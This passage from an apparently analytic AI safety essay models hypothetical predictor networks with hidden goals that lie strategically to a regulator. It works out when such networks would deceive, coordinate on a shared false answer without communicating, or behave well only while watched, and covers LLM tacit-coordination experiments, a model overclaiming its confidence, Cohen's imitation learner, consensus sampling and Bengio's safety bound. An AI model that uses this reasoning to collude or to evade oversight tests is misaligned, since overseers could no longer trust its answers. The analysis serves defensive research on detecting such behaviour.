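In Sobel's model, an enemy loses all credibility after one lie. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers whose information is unreliable. Because even an honest adviser is sometimes wrong, a dishonest one can mislead the public repeatedly without anyone being sure that it lied. A predictor that gives probabilities is closer to this case, so a network might not have to save its credibility for a single lie.

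Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who holds back secret information to seem ignorant, so that the target acts more openly. A network could similarly hide what it knows. The differences between its answers and other networks' would then look like ordinary errors, so the regulator would have no particular reason to suspect a hidden goal.

People follow the theory only loosely. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), a sender gave a receiver information over twenty rounds, and the fifth round counted for more than the others. Some senders always told the truth, and the rest had aims opposed to the receiver's. The most profitable approach for these hostile senders was to tell the truth until the fifth round and then lie, but they did this only about a quarter of the time. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie took no extra care in the fifth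 round.

If networks with hidden goals were as inconsistent as these senders, they would lie at different times, and comparing their answers would often expose them. More capable networks would presumably behave more as the theory predicts. The receivers' behavior in the experiment is more worrying, because they relaxed after a few honest rounds even though they knew that the fifth was the important one.

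### When trust has no further use

An adviser with no future has no reputation to protect. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, solves a game with two rounds by starting from the last one. A policy maker wants to know whether the truth is 0 or 1, which are equally likely. The adviser has a private indication that is right with probability $\gamma$. A good adviser wants what the policy maker wants, and a biased adviser always wants the policy maker to believe 1. In the last round, the good adviser reports the indication truthfully and the biased adviser reports 1 regardless. If the policy maker thinks the adviser is good with probability $\lambda$, a report of 1 raises the probability of 1 to

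$$\frac{1-\lambda+\lambda\gamma}{2-\lambda}$$

If the adviser's indication is right 90% of the time and there is an even chance that the adviser is good, a report of 1 raises the policy maker's confidence that 1 is correct from 50% to 63%. If the policy maker is 90% sure that the adviser is good, the same report raises it to 83%. A biased adviser sometimes tells the truth in the first round because a good reputation gives it this extra influence in the last.

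The last round should therefore separate advisers with different goals. The same is true of networks, and more strongly than Morris's model implies, because the prospect of retirement removes two terms. $T$ becomes zero, so a network no longer loses anything by lying. The shared gain on the review question also becomes zero, because it consisted entirely of influence over later decisions that the network will never make. Only $s_i(x)$, the part that depends on the network's own goal, remains. On its last day, the copper network would lie about both the mine and the smelter, but would have no reason to lie about the doctors' review.

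This holds only if the network believes that it is about to retire and doesn't expect a successor with the same goal.

There is some evidence that a current language model responds to how much the future counts. Arghal and colleagues had one play the agent in their game and told it its true chance of success at each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. When the present fee mattered more than later ones, it changed its behaviour in the way the theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation. But it made the same change when its reputation was secure, where the theory predicts something different. The model was playing a game about fees, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a predictor trained on fixed data would have such a goal.

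A good adviser may also lie in Morris's first round. Suppose a fourth network cares only about patients. The honest answer on the review is 20%, but a network that wanted more influence would also give a low figure. The fourth network might therefore answer 30% so that the ministry keeps listening to it about other matters, where its advice could save lives. The regulator would then see three answers of 4% and one of 30%, none of them honest.

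### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers represent the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each thing that can happen, and assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions that would make a given course of behaviour optimal. This set always includes the function that gives zero to everything, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

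The set also contains goals that people would very much want to tell apart. Suppose a network answers one important question a year for up to three years and can stop at any point by lying. If it values honesty, it gets 1 point for each honest answer. If it is only building up trust to exploit later, it gets nothing for the honest answers themselves, but when it stops, it collects 1 point for each one it has given. Stopping after one, two or three honest answers is worth 1, 2 or 3 points under either goal, so a network with either goal gives all three.

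The general form of this is potential shaping. Let $r$ be a reward function, $s$ the situation before an action $a$, and $s'$ the situation after it. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number to each situation, and define

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is now the weight of the next step relative to the present one. When the rewards are added up over time, each $\Phi$ term cancels with one from the following step, except for the term that belongs to the starting situation, which no action can change. So $r$ and $r'$ rank every plan the same way. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\Phi$ is minus the number of honest answers on which the network has not yet collected.

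*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that an observer who sees an agent's behaviour in a single fixed environment can determine its reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations the agent never reaches. The second exception matters for hidden goals because the copper network and the pi network differ in what they would do with influence they don't yet have. While the doctors' review is in place, neither network reaches the situations where that difference would show.

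### Situations that would separate the goals

Changing the environment can remove much of this ambiguity. Suppose there is only a 40% chance each year that the network will still be in use the next. For the network that values honesty, stopping after one, two or three answers is now worth 1, 1.4 or 1.56, so it still gives all three. For the one that collects at the end, the same plans are worth 1, 0.8 and 0.48, so it lies straight after its first honest answer. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a general proof that goals which produce the same behaviour at one discount rate can rank plans differently at another. (A discount rate measures how much less an agent values later rewards, and a chance of being retired has the same effect.)

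Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect knowledge of an agent's best behaviour doesn't determine its reward. They then consider agents that choose better options more often than worse ones, so that the frequencies of their choices reveal how much better each option is. They show that an observer who sees two such agents pursue the same reward, under different discount rates or in environments that work differently, can usually determine the reward up to a constant. Adding a constant, such as 5 points, to every outcome changes no choice.

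Two environments may not be enough to identify the reward if they are too much alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an observer still can't tell an altered reward from the original when one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce that same altered reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact tests for whether two environments are enough, and extends them to three. For a predictor, another thousand readmission questions would amount to the same environment again, but a question it meets just before retirement would be a different one.

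The theorems require an observer to know the agent's full behaviour in both environments and how each environment works, which is more than a regulator could supply. To identify a hidden goal, the observer would also need to know how the network believes its environment works, since a network that doubts the announcement of its retirement will act as though it will keep running. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, adds that an observer normally sees only how a system behaves under observation. Young imagines an AI gardener that plants native flowers whenever its owner visits and replaces them with plain grass, which is easier to maintain, once the owner has gone. More visits would not reveal its goal unless the owner came unexpectedly.

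However, the disagreement test requires less than the theorems provide. The regulator needs only one question that the networks' goals lead them to answer differently, and doesn't have to work out that one network's goal is copper and another's is digits of pi.

An input that separates the goals has to differ in kind from those the networks already answer alike. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to detect when an AI system reaches a familiar result in an unfamiliar way, gives an example from arithmetic in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*. The Fermat test checks whether a number $n$ is prime by raising a smaller number to the power $n$ and dividing by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always the number you started with. The same is true for 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, so repeating the test with every possible starting number would never show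 that 561 isn't prime. A stricter test shows it immediately. Dividing $2^{280}$ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing $2^{140}$ by 561 leaves 67. If 561 were prime, the second remainder could only have been 1 or 560.

ARC also notes that people knew the Fermat test long before they had the sharper tests, and that nobody has an automatic way to get from the Fermat test to those. The post gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of "different mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and strong enough for ARC's purpose of detecting when an AI system has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it.

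A question would separate the copper and pi networks more clearly if it held the total amount of AI influence fixed and asked where that influence should go. Suppose the ministry has already decided to stop checking one kind of permit, and asks for the probability that this would do less harm for mines than for computing centres. AI predictors gain the same influence either way, so that gain doesn't affect their answers. If the honest answer is 50%, the copper network answers higher and the pi network answers lower. The chess network answers 50% if it has no stake in either, but if it expects people to play most of their chess online, it also wants more computing centres, and its answer will be close to the pi network's.

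## Could networks that never communicate settle on the same false answer?

In the last section, the copper, pi and chess networks chose their answers as if nobody would compare them. But a regulator who runs the disagreement test does compare the answers, and a capable network would probably expect this. Each network then has to consider what the other two will answer, without being able to communicate with them.

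Suppose, as before, that each network would lose trust worth 100 if its lie were exposed. If a network gives a false answer that differs from the others, the regulator sees the gap, investigates, and has a 0.9 chance of exposing the lie. If all three networks shift their answers together, there is no gap, and the chance of exposure stays at 0.05.

### The test deters the lies it should find

Only the copper network gains from a false answer about the mine. Lying gains it 20, and without a comparison the expected loss from lying was 5, so it lied. With a comparison the expected loss is 90, so it gives the honest answer of 30%. The regulator sees three answers close to 30% and has no reason to suspect any of them.

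The same happens when the ministry asks which network will be the most accurate. All three answer honestly because no false figure suits them all. Any lie would leave a gap between their answers, and none of them could gain more than 40 by lying.

This helps anyone who needs the forecasts. But the copper network's goal is still more copper, and it would go back to lying about mines if the comparisons stopped. Because its answers now agree with those of the other networks, comparing them doesn't reveal that goal.

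The deterrent works even if the regulator compares only some of the answers. If the copper network believes that the regulator compares a random share $k$ of all questions, its chance of exposure on the mine question is $0.05 + 0.85k$, and lying is worth the risk only if $k$ is below about 18%. A regulator who compared a random quarter of the answers would get honest forecasts about mines, as long as the networks knew about the policy. To catch the copper network in a lie, which might reveal its hidden goal, the regulator would have to make it think that comparisons are rare, instead of announcing the policy, and then compare its answers anyway.

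### Two stable outcomes on the review question

On the doctors' review, all three networks gain 40 if the ministry believes the false 4% instead of the honest 20%. For any one network, the result now depends on what the others do:

| This network's answer | The others answer 20% | The others answer 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 40 − 90 = −50 | 40 − 5 = 35 |

If the others are honest, this network should be honest too, because lying alone would cost it 50. If the others lie, it should lie, because it gains 35. Both outcomes are therefore stable, meaning that no network can do better by changing only its own answer. (Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.)

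Let $p$ be the chance, in this network's estimate, that both of the others will answer 4%. Lying pays when

$$40 > 90(1-p) + 5p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{50}{85} \approx 0.59$$

A network would answer honestly if it thought the others were equally likely to lie or be honest. Lying would be its better choice only if it were more than about 59% confident that the others would lie.

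The confidence each network needs falls as the stakes rise. If dropping the review were worth 80 to each network, 12% confidence would be enough. It might be worth only 13 if ministries averaged the networks' answers and each network had to share control of later decisions, and then each would need 91% confidence. The test is therefore weakest on the questions that offer the most influence.

Better detection of gaps doesn't help much. If the regulator were certain to expose any network whose false answer differed from the others, the threshold would rise only from 59% to 63%. It would still be stable for every network to lie, because that outcome depends on the 5% risk the networks run when they all agree. To prevent this, the regulator would have to raise that risk above 40% by some means other than comparing answers.

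### What the figures leave out

These invented figures simplify the situation in ways that matter. For example, the gain of 40 is the same whether or not the others lie. But if the ministry averaged answers of 4%, 20% and 20%, it would get about 15% and keep the review, so a network that lied alone would gain nothing. Accounting for this raises the threshold to 72%.

The table also assigns a payoff of zero to a network that is honest when the others lie. In practice, the regulator might investigate, expose the other two, and rely on the honest network from then on. If that were worth 20 to the honest network, the confidence threshold for lying would be 77%. If it were worth more than 35, no level of confidence would make lying worthwhile, and all three lying would no longer be a stable outcome.

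A regulator who trusted the majority would instead make the shared lie easier to sustain, because an honest answer of 20% would look like the outlier next to two answers of 4%. If the honest network expected to lose 30 by being blamed for the gap, the threshold would drop to 43%.

Finally, $p$ is the chance that every other network lies, because one honest answer is enough to produce a gap. If a network treats the other two as independent, it needs to be about 77% confident that each will lie. With nine others, it needs to be about 94% confident in each. This supports the emphasis on using many networks in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which concludes that people can readily avoid collusion among question-answering systems. But adding networks helps less if they are so alike that they will probably all lie or all be honest, in which case ten networks are little better than two.

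Drexler also wanted to give the systems opposed roles, and a result from economics supports this. *A model of expertise* (2001), by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, analyses a decision maker who can consult two perfectly informed but biased experts, one after the other. Consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. The three networks are like experts with the same bias on the review question, but they are biased in different directions on the question of which network is the most accurate, where comparing their answers keeps them honest.

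### Finding the same falsehood

How confident could a network be that the others will lie and choose the same figure? The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. If they picked at random, they would match one time in a hundred. But people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

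An announced cut-off of 5% is a focal point, because each network can expect the others to answer just below it. Without the announcement, they would have to guess. Suppose each network expects the others to choose a figure between 0% and 5%, with every value equally likely, and the regulator ignores gaps of up to 2 points. Two networks that both lied would land within 2 points of each other 64% of the time, so lying would pay only if each were at least 92% confident that the other would lie. Three lying networks would all land within 2 points of one another only 35% of the time, so lying wouldn't pay even if each were certain that the others would lie.

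Aharon and colleagues tested how well language models find focal points. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one version, they told each model that it would earn points only if it chose the same option as another model. On the Nottingham questions, Meta's Llama models matched each other 2.5 times as often as they would have by choosing at random, compared with 2.2 times for people. On a question with five options, that means matching about 50% and 44% of the time. When the researchers pooled models from different developers, people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions.

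A strong cue made a large difference. One question offered a choice of five times in the week, including Monday morning and Saturday night. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Saturday night, but the models tended to split between two answers. When the researchers told the models to answer as people from Nottingham would, nearly all of them chose Saturday night, and a pair of answers matched about 95% of the time. Nobody would give predictors such a hint about how to lie, but a published cut-off might have the same effect.

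Aharon and colleagues varied how long OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B reasoned before answering, and found no clear improvement in coordination. With more reasoning, it often wrote a longer argument and then chose the first option on the list, which doesn't help models coordinate because the researchers had shuffled the order. The models also did badly on questions that called for common sense about numbers. This is mildly reassuring, since a predictor's false answer is usually a number.

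The regulator may be unable to predict where networks would converge, though. When offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many people chose 2000, while many of the models chose 1979, the only prime number in the list.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. Without communicating, two players each decide who should get each of several discs on a board. If they agree about a disc, its owner receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. GPT-oss-120B, paired with the recorded choices of people, rarely caused a dispute and behaved much like a player who gives each disc to whoever is nearest. The copper and pi networks are in a similar position, because both want AI predictors to have more influence but disagree about how to use it. A model that can divide up discs without communicating might also be able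 to put off a conflict about copper and computing.

These models knew they were playing a game in which the aim was to match. Most models in the main analysis are also much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. The results show that models have some ability to coordinate without communicating, but not that predictors would use it to lie.

### Networks that resemble each other

In these experiments, models from the same family coordinated much better than models from different families, because their answers varied less. This is a problem for the disagreement test, because the shared data and prior that keep honest answers close together also make it easier for each network to predict which false answer the others would give. Networks from different developers would be worse at predicting each other's false answers, but their honest answers would also differ more, so the regulator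 would have to tolerate larger gaps between answers.

Similar networks may also reason in similar ways. If the copper network concludes that lying about the review would serve its goal, it can expect a network with nearly the same training to have concluded the same. Similarity can support honesty too, because a network that leans towards honesty can expect the others to lean the same way, which makes it more confident in its honest answer. Similarity strengthens whichever expectation the networks already have, so a small change in the question could move all of them from one stable outcome to the other.

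Networks can also learn what answers to expect from each other if their training data include records of earlier deployments. Suppose an earlier generation of predictors answered 4% when another ministry asked about a similar review, and the ministry published the answers. Every network in the next generation would have read about it and would know which figure to choose without exchanging messages. If the published answers had been honest, they would instead give later networks reason to expect honesty.

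### Doubt about whether the others have goals

A network with a hidden goal can't tell whether the other networks have one. A network without a hidden goal will answer 20%, and one such answer is enough to create a gap. If hidden goals were rare, a network that had one would predict that the others didn't, and would answer honestly.

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare. Their upper bound on the chance of training one is the largest share of dangerous predictors among networks that fit the training target equally well, multiplied by the factor by which training might accidentally increase that share. If the share is one in a million and training raises it tenfold, the chance is at most one in 100,000. They expect the share to be small because serious harm usually requires a predictor to understate risks consistently across many questions, and a random network is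 very unlikely to do that.

Both numbers describe the training method, which was the same for every network in the group. If that method accidentally favours networks with goals, it does so for all of them. So a network that can tell it has a hidden goal has evidence about the others that the developers lack.

Suppose the developers think it equally likely that their training method gives hidden goals to 90% of networks or to 5%. They would then put the chance that two given networks both have goals at about 41%. The copper network knows that it has a goal itself, which is much more likely under the first possibility, so it should put the chance of that possibility at about 95% and the chance that both of the others have goals at about 77%. That is above the 59% threshold, while the developers' estimate is below it. The copper network would also need to think that the others' goals are long-term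 and that they would reach the same conclusion about lying, so 77% is an upper limit on its confidence.

If the developers' alternatives were 10% and 0.1%, the copper network would estimate only about a 1% chance that both of the others have hidden goals, and it would answer truthfully. So if hidden goals are rare under every plausible account of training, networks that have them are unlikely to risk a shared lie.

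### Lying at the same moment

In 2021, researchers debated a closely related problem in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Cohen, who later worked with Bengio on the Scientist AI papers, proposed a program that learns to imitate a person. It considers many models of that person, and when plausible models disagree about what the person would do, it asks the person. Some of the models may be deceivers that predict correctly until a false prediction would serve a goal of their own. Like the networks in the disagreement test, these models don't communicate.

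Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, described a difficult case in which only one of 1,000 models is right. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, the other 999 models all make the same catastrophic prediction. On each of the other 999 decisions, a different one of those deceptive models wrongly predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic, while the rest predict correctly. The program can't tell the real danger from the false alarms, so it has to ask the person about all 1,000 decisions.

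Cohen doubted that deceivers would spread themselves out like this. Some moments are much better for a lie than others because more depends on the answer, so many deceivers would choose the same moments. A single question to the person would then eliminate all of them. Spreading out the attempts would exhaust the person's willingness to answer, which would help the deceivers still waiting but not those that had used up their attempts. Cohen called exhausting the person in this way a public good, something that benefits a whole group but that no single member has a reason to provide.

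Christiano replied that deceivers could spread out their lies for selfish reasons. A competent deceiver lies only when it thinks the program may not ask, so if a popular moment to lie carries a 99.99% risk of discovery, it would do better to choose a less popular one with a small risk. He compared the deceivers to firms that can sell in many countries, which wouldn't all crowd into the most attractive ones until nobody could make a profit there. Cohen accepted the reasoning about risk but denied that less popular moments would be safer. The program decides whether to ask after the models have made their predictions, so a deceiver that lies alone also triggers a question, as long as the program still considers an honest model plausible.

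Christiano's point about competence applies to the mine question. Once the copper network predicts that its answer will be compared with others, it stops giving a false answer there and gives one only where the risk of being caught is lower. The disagreement test may include such questions, because the risk depends on whether the other networks will also give false answers.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, asked why deceivers couldn't coordinate. Cohen answered that each has only one chance and no causal contact with the others. If two deceivers cooperate by spacing out their lies, a third that ignores the arrangement benefits just as much. Hubinger responded that models which do cooperate are also possible. They could imitate the honest model perfectly until their combined weight was large enough that the program stopped consulting the honest model, and then all lie at once.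 Cohen thought a cooperative disposition would make a model more complex, and so less likely under a prior that favours simple models. Cohen added that the program could keep the honest model in consideration by setting a low enough bar for counting a model as plausible.

Cohen's argument about free riders is persuasive where cooperation requires a sacrifice, but the review question doesn't require one. If the other two networks answer 4%, the copper network gains 35 by doing the same and nothing by answering honestly. It only needs to expect the others to lie, and doesn't have to be cooperative or use an unusual theory of decision-making.

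Another commenter suggested that deceivers might be partly aligned with each other. If a deceiver's own attempt to take control had a 0.1% chance of success and a 99.9% chance of ending the whole experiment, it might prefer that another deceiver take control. Cohen conceded that this was possible but expected it to be uncommon. A deceiver with an arbitrary goal would probably see very little value in either a world that people control or one that another deceiver controls.

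This depends on the goals, as the values assigned earlier to the copper and pi networks show. For the copper network, a computing boom was worth 0.4 and keeping the doctors' review was worth 0.3, so it would gain a little if the pi network got its way. For the pi network, a mining boom was worth 0.2 and keeping the review was worth 0.3, so it would lose if the copper network got its way. The pi network has a reason to join the lie only if it expects a good share of the influence afterwards. If Cohen is right about most goals, shared influence is worth less than it first appears, and the threshold for lying is higher than 59%.

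### Giving the same answer

The 2021 debate was mainly about whether deceivers would lie at the same moment, not whether they would give the same false answer. In Cohen's program, the honest model stays among the plausible ones, as the proofs require. If all the deceivers lie at once, they disagree with the honest model, so the program asks the person, whose answer exposes them all whether or not their false predictions match. An overseer who still has one honest model is therefore better off when the deceivers lie at the same moment.

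A regulator whose networks all have hidden goals has no such protection. If all three networks lie about the review on the same day but answer 4%, 12% and 35%, the regulator will still see that they disagree and investigate. If they all answer 4%, the regulator will see nothing unusual.

Cohen argued in the same discussion that deceivers with different goals must make different false predictions to have different effects. This is true once the doctors' review is gone, but the networks are not yet trying to have different effects when they answer the review question.

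## How likely is it that no network in the group is honest?

The disagreement test misses a shared lie only if every network tells it. If four networks answer 4% on the doctors' review and a fifth honestly answers 20%, the regulator sees a 16-point gap. The gap would be the same if 99 networks gave the false answer and one gave the honest one.

A network that disagrees with the others may still have a hidden goal, as long as this particular false answer doesn't advance that goal. On the mine question, the pi network's honest answer exposes the copper network. The important number is how many networks answer a given question honestly, which can be more than the number with no hidden goal.

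The honest network's answer helps only if the regulator treats its difference from the other answers as a warning. The median of the five answers is 4%, which would end the review. The average is 7.2%, which would keep the review open, but with 19 liars and one honest network the average would fall to 4.8%. A regulator who acted on the highest estimate of harm would keep the review open however many of the other networks lied.

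The drawback of that caution grows with the size of the group. Under the jury theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, the majority of a group of independent advisers, each more likely to be right than wrong, becomes almost certain to be right as their number rises. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that visible dissent also becomes almost certain, even among ideal advisers. If each adviser is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, three advisers disagree on 27% of the questions and nine disagree on 61%, although the majority of nine is right 99.9% of the time.

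Forecasts behave similarly. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest and lowest answers are typically about 2 points apart in a group of two and nearly 5 apart in a group of ten. A 16-point lie would still stand out, but a drop from 3% to 0.5% caused by a guardrail might not.

### Acting only where the plausible models agree

The 2021 debate about deceivers concerned a program that imitates a person and, when plausible models disagree, asks that person what to do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) defines the program exactly and proves what it guarantees.

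The program gives each model of the person a weight and updates the weights whenever the person acts. It counts a model as leading if the model's weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, the program finds the lowest probability that any leading model assigns and takes the action with that probability. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the program asks the person.

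Suppose the person approves or refuses permits, and three leading models give approval probabilities of 90%, 85% and 20%. The program approves 20% of the time, refuses 10% and asks 70%. Without the third model, it would approve 85% of the time, refuse 10% and ask 5%.

If one of the leading models is exactly right about the person, the program never takes an action on its own more often than the person would. Even if a thousand deceptive models all predicted a catastrophic action, the program wouldn't take it on its own if the correct model gave it a probability of zero.

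The correct model therefore has to stay among the leading ones. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million and $\alpha$ is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9%. They also prove that the program's chance of asking shrinks towards zero over time.

In their toy example, the program imitated a travel agent who chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million possible models of the agent and ran for 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which brought a request. It asked the agent about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The proven limit is far looser. If all the models started with equal weight, the limit on the sum of the cubes of the program's chances of asking would be a 51-digit number. The theorem shows that questions eventually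 become rare, but gives no useful estimate of when.

The results assume that one of the models is exactly right, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many realistic settings. Setting $\alpha$ also requires an estimate of $w$, and they have no general advice on how to get one.

The first assumption matters because a deceptive model might happen to have information about the person that the most honest model lacks. Suppose the two start with equal weight, and the deceptive model gives twice the probability to what the person does each time this information is relevant. The honest model's weight relative to the deceptive one then halves each time. After about 30 such occasions it falls below a billionth, and the program stops consulting the honest model. A regulator who retired whichever network disagreed most often with the others could lose the honest one in a similar way.

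Unlike the program, the regulator also can't settle a disagreement by asking the person. On the doctors' review, one honest network gives a warning, but the regulator still has to find out which answer is right.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for outputs such as computer code. The method uses $k$ models and assumes that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it picks a model at random, takes an output from it, and looks up the probability that every model gives to that output. It accepts the output with probability

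$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds, it declines to answer.

Suppose there are three models, and two are assumed to be safe. They give an ordinary program probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3%, so the method accepts it with probability 1.5/2, or 75%. Another program contains a security hole that one model planted. That model gives the program a probability of 30%, and the other two each give it one in a million, so the method accepts it with a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

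Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The bound holds for any definition of unsafe, and nobody has to recognise an unsafe output. It also holds when $s$ is 1, so a single safe model is enough to block a harm, but one unsafe model can then make the method decline to answer every time.

The limit on how often the method declines to answer holds only if more than half the models are safe and the safe models' outputs overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model assigns to each output. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of getting no answer is at most $0.9^R$ after $R$ rounds. That is 35% after 10 rounds and 12% after 20, but going from 10 rounds to 20 also doubles the limit on risk. Even harmless language models may overlap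 very little on long texts. Kalai and colleagues note that overlap and agreement are the same thing for yes-or-no decisions, so the method should suit predictors better than chatbots.

One test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never did. It returned no picture 37% of the time with one round, but always returned one with four rounds. This was an easy case, because the dishonest source gave its own pictures a probability of 1 and everything else 0.

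If all three models planted the same security hole with the same probability, the method would accept it immediately. Kalai and colleagues say that assuming some of the models are safe is neither trivial nor inherently justified. Kalai admitted in a 2025 talk to not knowing how to get good models.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) notes that the limit on how often the method declines to answer no longer holds once half or more of the models are unsafe. It proposes a variant that always returns an output. This would be more convenient for ordinary users, but a regulator looking for hidden goals would lose the refusal to answer, which is the most informative result.

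### Five networks and one training recipe

Both methods need an honest or safe member, so it matters how likely a group is to have none. If each of five networks independently has a hidden goal with probability 0.1, the probability that all five have one is $0.1^5$, or 0.00001.

The networks share a training recipe, however, and something in it might give every network a goal. For example, the developers might accidentally break a rule of consequence-invariant training. If the chance of a common flaw like this is $c$, and each network otherwise acquires a goal with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ networks have one is

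$$c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

With $c$ at 5% and $p$ at 10%, the figures are:

| Networks in the group | All have a goal, with no common flaw | All have a goal, with a 5% chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.001% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.000% |

With five networks, the common flaw makes it about 5,000 times more likely that none is honest. Because of the flaw, the second and third networks remove most of the risk that adding networks can remove, and the next hundred would remove almost none.

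A common cause can make hidden goals more likely without making them certain. Suppose the developers think the recipe is equally likely to produce hidden goals in 20% of networks or in none. Each network then has a 10% chance of a hidden goal, and the chance that all five have one is 0.016%, which is 16 times what it would be if the networks were independent. If the recipe instead has a one in nine chance of producing hidden goals in 90% of networks, and otherwise produces none, the risk for each network is still 10%, but the chance that all five have hidden goals is 6.6%. For a given risk per network, uncertainty about the recipe always raises the chance that all five have hidden goals, so a developer who knows only the risk for one network knows very little about the risk for the group.

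Training the networks with different recipes would help, as long as the recipes really had different flaws.

The 5% figure is worrying because of instrumental convergence, which means that networks with different goals can favour the same false answer. The copper, pi and chess networks, for example, all gain from the end of the doctors' review. If networks told the same lie only when they had the same goal, and there were 1,000 equally likely goals, the chance that all five had the same one would be one in a trillion, even with a flaw that gave every network a goal.

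In the decision tree used earlier, three quarters of random goals favoured it. The chance that five random goals all favour it is $0.75^5$, or 24%, which brings the 5% down to about 1.2%. With the less biased tree, where the share was four sevenths, the result is 0.3%. These results are only rough, because the shares depended heavily on how one lists the outcomes. The networks also have to expect one another to lie, which lowers the chance further.

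Adding networks helps. If three quarters of possible goals favour the lie, the chance that all ten networks in a group have such goals is 5.6%, and the overall figure drops below 0.3%. This benefit comes from variety among the goals, so it would disappear if the flaw gave every network a similar goal, such as a wish to stay in use that they all learned from human writing.

### The 2026 safety theorem

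The answer therefore depends on the chance that training gives a network a harmful goal. Bengio and colleagues proved an upper bound on this chance in July 2026. In their theorem, the designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail in place raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with withholding every answer.

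Networks with lower loss, meaning answers closer to the honest ones, are more accurate. Bengio and colleagues sort networks into narrow bands by loss, so that they compare only networks that are about equally accurate. They then show that, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are random, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most $C \times R$. The overall share is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed $C \times R$ either. The argument for safety depends on reasons to think $C$ and $R$ are both small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

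To illustrate why $R$ should be small, they describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to many healthy users, the guardrail might have to pass 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 people. If 1% of the networks in a band made any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

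*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar argument using Go. If about one move in 100 is good, and a player needs 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$. The set of predictors that steer people towards a goal should be similarly tiny.

### One goal can produce all the errors

A strong Go program also wins, but it finds all its moves with one method rather than by being lucky a hundred times. Similarly, if the harm would serve a network's goal, the network could understate the risk of all 10,000 messages for that one reason. The number of errors then doesn't affect $R$, which depends on how many networks have such a goal.

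Suppose one network in a million is dangerous. The difference between that and $10^{-20{,}000}$ matters because of $C$. If training made dangerous networks 100,000 times more common, $10^{-20{,}000}$ would become $10^{-19{,}995}$, which is still negligible, but one in a million would become 10%, the chance assumed for each of the five networks.

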